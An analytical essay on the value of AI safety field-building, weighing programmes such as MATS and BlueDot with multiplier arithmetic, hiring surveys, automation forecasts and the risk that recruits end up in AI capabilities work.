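| Redwood Research, mostly for its bootcamps | 9 (3%) |
| MATS | 6 (2%) |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online course that BlueDot grew out of | 5 (2%) |

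University groups and career advice, the influences people named most often, have no published costs. MATS and the online course do, but they came near the bottom, partly because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when both were new. Bergal warns against treating the results as current.

She also lists reasons the answers may be skewed. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, whose contacts are more likely to credit field-building. Respondents also knew that the funder was asking, which may have brought to mind the programmes it funds. She writes that the team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

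Even without those biases, the survey could not measure the added chance. Most respondents had entered the field or come close, so the results don't show how many others went to the same groups and did something else. Eighty-two people named a university group, which could happen if the groups moved one member in ten into the field or one in a thousand.

Individual stories fill part of the gap. Bergal collected several and says she cherry-picked them to some extent. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge persuaded him to gather information about safety careers before worrying about a lifelong commitment, and put him in touch with people doing the work. He later came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street. The multiplier argument depends on cases like this, in which a cheap intervention reaches an able person with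 a strong alternative. But Nanda also lists a novel, a summer camp, a student group and several internships as influences, so his choice can't be credited to the call alone.

The formula counts only people who enter the field, so it leaves out what a programme does for people already in it. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. He was already doing safety research when he joined MATS in early 2023, so MATS did not raise his chance of entering the field. He then founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

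### Kidd's growth target

In a November 2025 post, Kidd applied the multiplier argument to the whole field instead of one career. He argued that AI safety undervalues founders and field-builders compared with researchers and prolific writers, which steers talented people away from starting organisations. He wrote that growing the field 10 to 100 times in eight years would take "multiplicative capacity, not just marginal hires", and estimated that the number of researchers in post was growing by only 25% a year.

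The arithmetic supports him less than it seems to. The table starts from the 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count.

| Yearly growth | Growth over eight years | People after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25, Kidd's estimate | 6 times | 6,600 |
| 1.33 | 10 times | 11,000 |
| 1.40, from McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 | 15 times | 16,000 |
| 1.54, from 80,000 Hours' figures for 2017 to 2025 | 31 times | 34,000 |
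| 1.78 | 100 times | 110,000 |

At Kidd's rate, the field adds a net 25 people a year for every 100 it has. Growing tenfold, the lower end of the target, would take a net 33 per 100 each year, a moderate increase of about a third. Growing a hundredfold, the upper end, would take 78, more than three times Kidd's rate, and the field would have to work very differently.

The field as a whole may already be growing fast enough for the lower end. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 400 people in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. The technical side doubled to 600 by 2025, a factor of 1.26 a year, which matches Kidd's figure for researchers. The non-technical side grew from 100 to 500, a factor of 1.71 a year. The combined factor is 1.40 a year, which is probably too high because some of the growth comes from McAleese finding organisations he had missed earlier.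 The 1.54 figure is no better a guide to future growth, because it starts from a few dozen people in 2017, when one new organisation could double the field.

Kidd's figures for applications are more informative. Copies of his post differ on how fast applications to mentor at MATS are growing, but even the lower figure, 1.5 times a year, would mean 26 times as many in eight years, well within his target. If the number of people employed in the field grows much more slowly than this, the field is shorter of jobs than of people who want them. This supports Kidd's case for founders, who create jobs, more than his case for training programmes, which create applicants.

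One critic in the comments thought the argument supported the opposite conclusion, that anyone who only wants the field to be bigger should join a large organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb a lot of talent. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more to scale safety research by starting a new research organisation or training programme.

### Recruits who recruit others

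A recruit may bring in more people, and some of the largest claims for field-building depend on this. Kidd attended Icecone, a workshop on AI risk in Berkeley in the winter of 2021–22. He says that without it he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS scale. Hobbhahn then went through MATS and founded Apollo, which employs researchers.

Credit shrinks quickly along a chain like this. Suppose that Kidd had a 50% chance of helping to scale MATS without the workshop, that MATS had a 50% chance of reaching Hobbhahn without Kidd, and that Apollo had a 50% chance of existing without MATS. The workshop's share of the credit for Apollo is then one eighth, which could still be an excellent return on one workshop.

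If each recruit brings in *r* others of the same ability, who each bring in *r* more, and so on, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) recruits for every original one. Later generations add 25% to the original number when *r* is 0.2 and double it when *r* is 0.5. If each generation takes three years to produce the next, a 20% discount rate cuts the gain at *r* = 0.5 from 100% to about 34%. A gain of that size would raise the invented course's multiplier from 2.5 to 3.4.

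The Center for AI Safety chose its 20% discount rate because early research attracts more researchers, so the rate already includes some of the field's growth through its own members. Using that rate with this sum, while crediting later generations to the recruits but not to the field-builder's own research, counts that growth twice in favour of field-building. An estimate can use a growth-based discount rate or credit later generations separately, but it shouldn't do both.

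The multiplier argument also assumes that the chain of recruitment ends in direct work. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* objects to treating community-building as a substitute for research, because the impact of community-building depends on technical researchers solving the problems at some point. It concludes that putting a big fraction of the effort elsewhere is probably a misallocation. This isn't an argument against field-building when there are few field-builders. But a recruiter who only produces recruiters has produced no safety work yet, and if advanced AI is a few years away, there may be time for only one or two generations of recruits.

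### Marginal hires

Bergal advises "marginal hires" at organisations such as Redwood Research, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams to choose field-building over a research or policy job. If one of these people turns down the job, the organisation hires someone else, so the direct work given up is only the difference between the two candidates. If the next candidate is 70% as good, the field loses 0.3 years of research for each year the first person spends in field-building, and the invented course's multiplier rises from 2.5 to 8.3.

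The same correction applies to the field-building job. Suppose someone else would have run the course and added three percentage points to each participant's chance instead of five. The organiser then adds only two points, and the multiplier falls from 8.3 to 3.3. If the organiser would also have been irreplaceable as a researcher, it falls further to 1.

The argument therefore depends heavily on which job is harder to fill, and 80,000 Hours has some evidence that it is the field-building job. One round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for organisers of university safety groups have so far gone into research. But 80,000 Hours also reports that the best candidate for a safety job is often much better than the second-best, and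 in those cases a strong researcher gives up much more than 0.3 years.

The people recommending this path are not independent of each other. 80,000 Hours quotes Bergal's claim with approval and thanks her for feedback on its article, and her team funds 80,000 Hours. Bergal also followed her own advice by moving fully to field-building grants, after splitting her time between those and technical grants in 2021. She moved partly because she judged the field-building team's work several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks technical grantmaking opportunities look significantly better than they did then.

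Buck Shlegeris's view is a useful check, because Redwood, which he runs, would lose some of these hires. Asked about the claim in Bergal's post, he said he didn't know how many of them were capable of such work, but that those who were should strongly consider it. He described Redwood and MATS as two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He said it was very unclear which had done better, though he thought MATS was at least competitive.

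The advice was still current in October 2026, when BlueDot Impact published a staff member's post called *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*. But the move carries a personal risk because, according to 80,000 Hours, people generally find it easier to go from direct work to field-building than back again. One commenter on Bergal's post suggested that her team insure people against failure by paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they couldn't find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, but the commenter expected few people to need more than a few months of it.

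### Field-building alongside research

Direct work also brings people into the field, so the choice between it and field-building is rarely all or nothing. 80,000 Hours cites an academic who trains dozens of students while doing research, and SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that probably introduced many policymakers to the subject. In Bergal's survey, more people named Redwood, a research organisation, than MATS.

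Supervising fellows adds to the value of staying in research. Suppose a researcher supervises two MATS fellows a year. If 20% of fellows are additional, the middle guess in the earlier comparison of MATS's costs, and each additional fellow is worth 2.5 research years, the two fellows add one research year. If the researcher and MATS share the credit equally, the researcher's year is worth 1.5 research years instead of 1. Leaving to run the invented course would then have a multiplier of 1.7 instead of 2.5.

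Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that people undervalue field-building, but he thinks it complements research and that researchers should spend a larger share of their time on it. The formula favours this when the field-building takes few hours. Someone who spends 100 hours running the course for 20 people gives up a twentieth of a working year, and breaks even if the course raises each participant's chance of entering the field by a tenth of a percentage point. MATS began as a part-time project run by full-time students at Stanford.

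## What one more recruit is worth

In the multiplier formula, the invented course gained 2.5 research years for each year its organiser gave up, if every recruit does useful work at half the organiser's productivity. The next recruit may be worth much less because they take a job that someone equally good would have filled, need more supervision than their work justifies, fall behind AI systems, or end up making AI more dangerous.

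### What employers say a hire is worth

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of organisations in effective altruism, the charity movement that helped to popularise AI safety. It asked how much money would compensate them if a typical recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports medians of $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one. Eighteen respondents also said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their median answer was $2.5 million.

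80,000 Hours later advised readers not to rely on these numbers. The explanations in its article *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* include that respondents answered within a couple of minutes, and that some organisations raise money so easily that another donation means little to them. Keeping a recent hire also saves an organisation the cost of searching for a new one, while gaining a training programme's next graduate does not.

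In the article's worked example, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would use $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and zero. A candidate who produced $90,000 would cost the organisation $10,000 a year, although their work is only 10% less valuable than the third candidate's. Small differences in ability can therefore determine whether a recruit adds any net value, especially when managers are scarce.

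The newest survey with dollar values is Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which covered 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. It distinguished the value of hiring the best candidate instead of the runner-up from the value of filling the post instead of leaving it empty. It also asked how much money would benefit the whole community as much as gaining one person with a typical hire's potential.

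| Year | What respondents priced | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Losing a recent hire for three years (median) | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 2018 | Losing a recent hire for three years (median) | $450,000 | $3 million |
| 2024 | First choice over second choice (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | First choice over an empty post (mean) | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| 2024 | One more such person in the community (mean) | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

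Rethink Priorities suggested that a project recruiting one typical junior hire a year would seem to warrant a budget of $2 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with the other rows. A recruit who is only ever slightly better than the runner-up would need to win 23 junior jobs to add $2 million, and one who only fills posts that would otherwise stay empty would need seven or eight. Some recruits go on to senior jobs, so the figure isn't impossible. But respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, several found the questions too hard, and answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Respondents also came from organisations working on many causes, and the organisers had invited them mainly for their views on branding and funding.

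*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* gives a much lower figure, for something closer to AI safety training. A blogger asked readers with experience in alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare various goods with one extra technical researcher from a programme like MATS. By the median of the 50 usable answers, that researcher was worth as much as $125,000 in a good grantmaker's hands, or eight researchers per $1 million. The blogger warned that the estimates varied widely and that there were reasons not to trust the median.

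Which programmes are worth funding depends on whether an additional researcher is worth $125,000 or $2 million. At $2 million, every programme compared earlier costs much less per additional researcher than the researcher is worth. At $125,000, this is still true of AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, but MATS breaks even only if half of its placed fellows are additional, and ARENA costs too much, at roughly $195,000 per additional researcher.

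Someone from MATS commented that the survey's value, rounded down to $100,000, was still four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. This overstates the return because it counts every graduate as an additional researcher. If an extra place costs $24,400 and a researcher is worth $125,000, the place pays for itself when about 20% of such fellows are additional. The middle guess in the earlier comparison was also 20%, so an extra place would roughly break even, before counting any acceleration.

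Another commenter pointed out that the survey valued an average graduate, whereas a larger budget pays for the weakest person admitted. The MATS commenter agreed in principle and thought that, if applicants could be put in a single ranking, the last one admitted might be worth a little under 80% of the typical one. At 80%, the break-even share rises to about 24%. But the commenter thought no such ranking exists, because mentors choose by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same people. An extra fellow also sometimes lets MATS support a mentor it would otherwise have turned away.

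### More fellows than jobs

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued that the field was getting smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top 10% of research talent. They expected about 20 programmes to train at least 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and only about seven to train 300 non-research fellows. They based their argument on two years of running programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They wrote that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Posts for generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and people who run organisations, often attract hundreds of applications but at most five from people who meet the core requirements.

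In the 2024 survey, a junior hire was worth $272,222 compared with an empty post but only $88,737 compared with the second choice, about a third as much. The invented course's multiplier stays at 2.5 if its recruits fill posts that would have stayed empty, but falls to about 0.8 if they take research jobs that runners-up would have filled and the runners-up then leave the field.

The fall to 0.8 is the worst case. A runner-up may take another safety job and displace someone else, and so on until somebody leaves the field or fills an empty post. The field then gains the difference in value between the recruit and the last person in this chain, which can be large if the recruit is exceptional. This fits Kairos and Constellation's exception for the top 10%.

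They made the argument while announcing a training residency for 15 to 30 generalists, so they had an interest in making it. They claimed only that generalists are scarcer than researchers, not that they do more good. Other evidence supports the claim about scarcity. *Survey results* (2025), for which 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders which people they struggled to hire, lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), also from 80,000 Hours, adds research managers, who need some familiarity with the research but don't have to be great researchers.

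Generalists may also be cheap to train. Several of the 38 leaders said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough preparation for someone with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research. An experienced project manager who takes an online course and fills a post that has been empty for six months could be worth more than a MATS fellow who gets a job over a nearly equal candidate, at perhaps a fiftieth of the cost.

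Whether more generalists would fill those posts is less certain. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Another employer said each round produced at least 20 candidates who looked immediately qualified, yet positions across the field stay open for months. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person.

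If posts stay empty because employers hire cautiously, training more applicants will mostly add to the number of people still looking for work. The interviews can't show how common this is, because most of the professionals had responded to an earlier article about the problem, and the system probably hadn't worked for them. Some employers also had good reasons for caution. One found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

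Research fellowships are similarly cautious. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many also take fewer people than they have room for. A programme that leaves a place empty has judged that the next applicant isn't worth the mentor's time, even when the money is available.

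A programme may misjudge applicants near its admissions cutoff. Even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, and reviewers with thousands of applications spend little time on each. The weakest person admitted and the strongest person rejected are probably hard to tell apart, so the value of one more fellow is unlikely to drop sharply at the cutoff. The review concluded that new programmes should aim at senior people or the remaining hiring gaps, even though it relied heavily on posts by MATS and Coefficient Giving staff, who favour field-building. Its author had been in the field for four months.

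In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd disagrees that research has run out of room and lists areas that could absorb more people, such as AI control (keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are trying to cause harm), governance and interpretability. He also argues that growth could lower the average quality of researchers and still increase their total impact. That is true whenever the extra researchers do more good than is lost by supervising them. But a high total doesn't help someone choose between research and field-building now, because that choice depends on how much the next few recruits add.

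### Whether MATS cohorts have improved

A critic of Kidd's post thought rapid growth would also damage selection. The critic argued that people the field attracts and then rejects feel entitled to its resources, and that some learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which makes it harder for grantmakers and programmes to tell good applicants from bad ones. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it.

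Kidd puts the MATS acceptance rate at 4.3% for summer 2025, down from 33% three years earlier. The 4.3% figure counts everyone who began an application, and the rate is about 7% among those who finished every stage. MATS also became more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026.

As the critic objected, a falling acceptance rate doesn't show that fellows are better. Suppose a programme has 100 places and 300 applicants, so it accepts 33%. Then 2,000 weaker people start applying for the pay and the prestige. If the programme rejects all of them, its acceptance rate falls to 4.3% but its cohort is as good as before. If selectors mistakenly admit 1% of the newcomers, weaker people take 20 of the 100 places, and the cohort gets worse even though the acceptance rate has fallen. Kidd accepted that the rate wasn't counter-evidence by itself and said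 he had wanted to give the full picture.

The rise in mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores is stronger evidence, though Kidd had no charts ready. The critic found the mentor ratings most interesting and asked whether MATS could break them down by individual mentor. The average could have risen just because newer mentors care mostly about machine-learning skill. Ratings from mentors who have stayed since 2022, which MATS presumably has, would help show whether that explains the rise.

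Kidd and the critic came closest to agreeing about the kind of person MATS now trains. The critic said that half of a recent cohort couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was wrong, based on his own experience, but agreed that fellows probably spend far more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier. He considers that a good thing. MATS mostly places what it calls Iterators, who run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. It trains a smaller share of Connectors, who open up new lines of research, though Kidd believes their number has grown as the programme has.

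MATS fellows are probably better experimenters than earlier fellows were, but they probably know less, typically, about the overall problem. Whether the programme's next recruit is worth more than a recruit from 2022 depends on how much the field still needs experimenters.

### Recruits and AI systems

AI systems are taking over much of experimenters' work. A commenter on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that about half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability, because the systems will improve faster than they do.

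If that is right and those people contribute nothing, the invented course's multiplier halves to 1.25. It breaks even as long as 40% of recruits still outperform the AI systems. But with a one-year wait and 10% leaving each year, the multiplier falls from 1.4 to 0.7, which is below break-even. Automation also reduces the value of the recruits' research more than the value of the research the field-builder gives up, because the field-builder would do that research this year, when it is still useful, while the recruits would do theirs later, when AI may do it better.

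One person replied that most of the impact in AI safety comes from outside research, from helping others understand what is happening with AI and how to reduce the risk. The commenter answered that people who can't contribute to research would still struggle, because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them. The commenter also expected an AI agent to take over a recruit's job of managing AI agents if the recruit lacked a minimum of knowledge about AI safety, but agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

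Employers' expectations partly support the commenter. In late 2025, MATS interviewed teams at leading AI companies, and some said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Teams were moving towards AI agents that build entire features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they could see when the generated code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted the code uncritically, and someone then had to rewrite it.

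The interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over day-to-day experiments. Both forecasts are bad news for a programme that mostly trains Iterators. MATS had not formally checked its similar forecasts from 2024. When a reader asked how well they had held up, John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, replied that the AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years.

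Recruiting juniors may still be worthwhile even though employers expect to hire fewer of them, because somebody has to become the senior engineer who catches the bad code. The interviewees described research taste as the skill that matters most and is hardest to teach. A programme that gives people experience of choosing and abandoning projects should lose less value to automation than one that teaches them to run experiments. Kairos and Constellation, by contrast, saw automation as another reason to train generalists, because they thought AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work.

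### Recruits who do harm

A recruit can do worse than take up supervisors' time. A person who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 described such a case in the discussion of Kidd's post. The recruiter's clearest effect was on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) at OpenAI, and has worked on capabilities ever since.

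The recruiter called this "paradoxical impact", after drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. Their favourite example was Fritz Haber, who found a way to mass-produce fertiliser and explosives and may have both saved and killed millions of people. They still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. They worried that a few hours of recruiting can lead to decades of someone's work, which makes multipliers attractive and also dangerous, because the recruiter has little idea what that person will do. The people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about which work helps.

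Kidd shares the fear but feels better about MATS. He estimated that about 2% of its alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies. He said 22% of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, and that he could understand the view that this work only makes those companies look responsible. The recruiter said that in Kidd's position they would be very alarmed by the second group, but made no claim about whether MATS does more good than harm overall.

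By these figures, 80 of every 100 alumni work in safety and two work on capabilities. As a rough calculation, if all 80 do good and the two do harm, the harm done by each of the two would have to be 40 times the good done by the average safety alumnus to cancel the gains. If the 22 who do safety work at companies also do harm, 58 people do good and 24 do harm, and the threshold falls to about 2.4 times.

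These thresholds could be lower for two reasons. First, more than 2% of alumni may work on capabilities. A reply under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, apparently from someone at MATS, said eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, which would put about 10% of alumni on capabilities. Kidd's 2% may be lower because it covers only the leading companies. Second, the calculation credits MATS with every alum who now works in safety. If only a quarter of them are additional, MATS added 20 safety workers per 100 alumni. The table shows, for each case, how many times larger the harm from one capabilities worker would have to be than the good from one safety worker.

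| | Only capabilities work does harm | Safety work at companies does harm too |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on capabilities, every alumnus counted | 40 | 2.4 |
| 2% on capabilities, a quarter of safety alumni additional | 10 | 1.9 |
| 10% on capabilities, every alumnus counted | 8 | 1.8 |
| 10% on capabilities, a quarter of safety alumni additional | 2 | 0.9 |

The rows with a quarter additional understate MATS's effect because they assume that nobody would have gone into capabilities without it. Many fellows are machine-learning engineers, and some would surely have taken capabilities jobs otherwise.

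One argument suggests that even a threshold of 2 is far from being reached. A commenter used invented numbers to explain this argument, which Kidd had made earlier. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, one more person in each group increases the first by 0.01% and the second by 0.1%, so a capabilities recruit does about a tenth as much harm as a safety recruit does good. The person who gave the eight-to-one ratio thought a hundredth was more likely, though a tenth wasn't crazy.

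But the argument treats everyone in a group as average, and it assumes that safety work never speeds up capabilities. Another commenter doubted the second assumption because safety methods that work only on today's systems could make more powerful systems easier to deploy before anyone knows how to make those safe. On that view, the relevant thresholds are those in the right-hand column, which are close to 1.

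Averages also hide the rare person whose effect is enormous, so an average over MATS alumni can't rule out that one more recruit will found a company like DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. One commenter told Bergal that the founding of those three companies was, loosely speaking, a result of field-building around catastrophic risks, and that, counting them, field-building had probably done much more harm than good so far.

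Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She thought that without the movement the world would face the same dangers with less understanding of them and little extra time to prepare. She also expected field-building to speed up AI much less in future than it may have in the past, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons. In her post she named other ways to do harm, such as misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience, putting off potential allies, and giving power to people who make the field worse. She mentioned the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement who was later convicted of fraud, and still judged the overall record very positive.

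80,000 Hours also thinks harmful results are much rarer than good ones, partly because field-building mostly prompts people to think harder about their careers, and they tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. This is reassuring about people who drift into unsuitable jobs, but less so about the workshop participant, who may well have thought hard and concluded that OpenAI was the right place to work. Kidd pointed out that people in AI safety didn't regard OpenAI as a pariah at the time. He acknowledged that the same could happen with companies his alumni are joining now, and that a field growing fast enough to matter will send some people into counterproductive work. He wasn't sure what to do about it beyond encouraging alumni to be deliberate and to question their assumptions.

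Another person in the discussion with Bergal thought some field-building was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. Their rough test was whether a programme puts people in places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power, or in places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on. By that test, MATS should worry more about the 22% of alumni doing safety work at companies than about the 2% working on capabilities.
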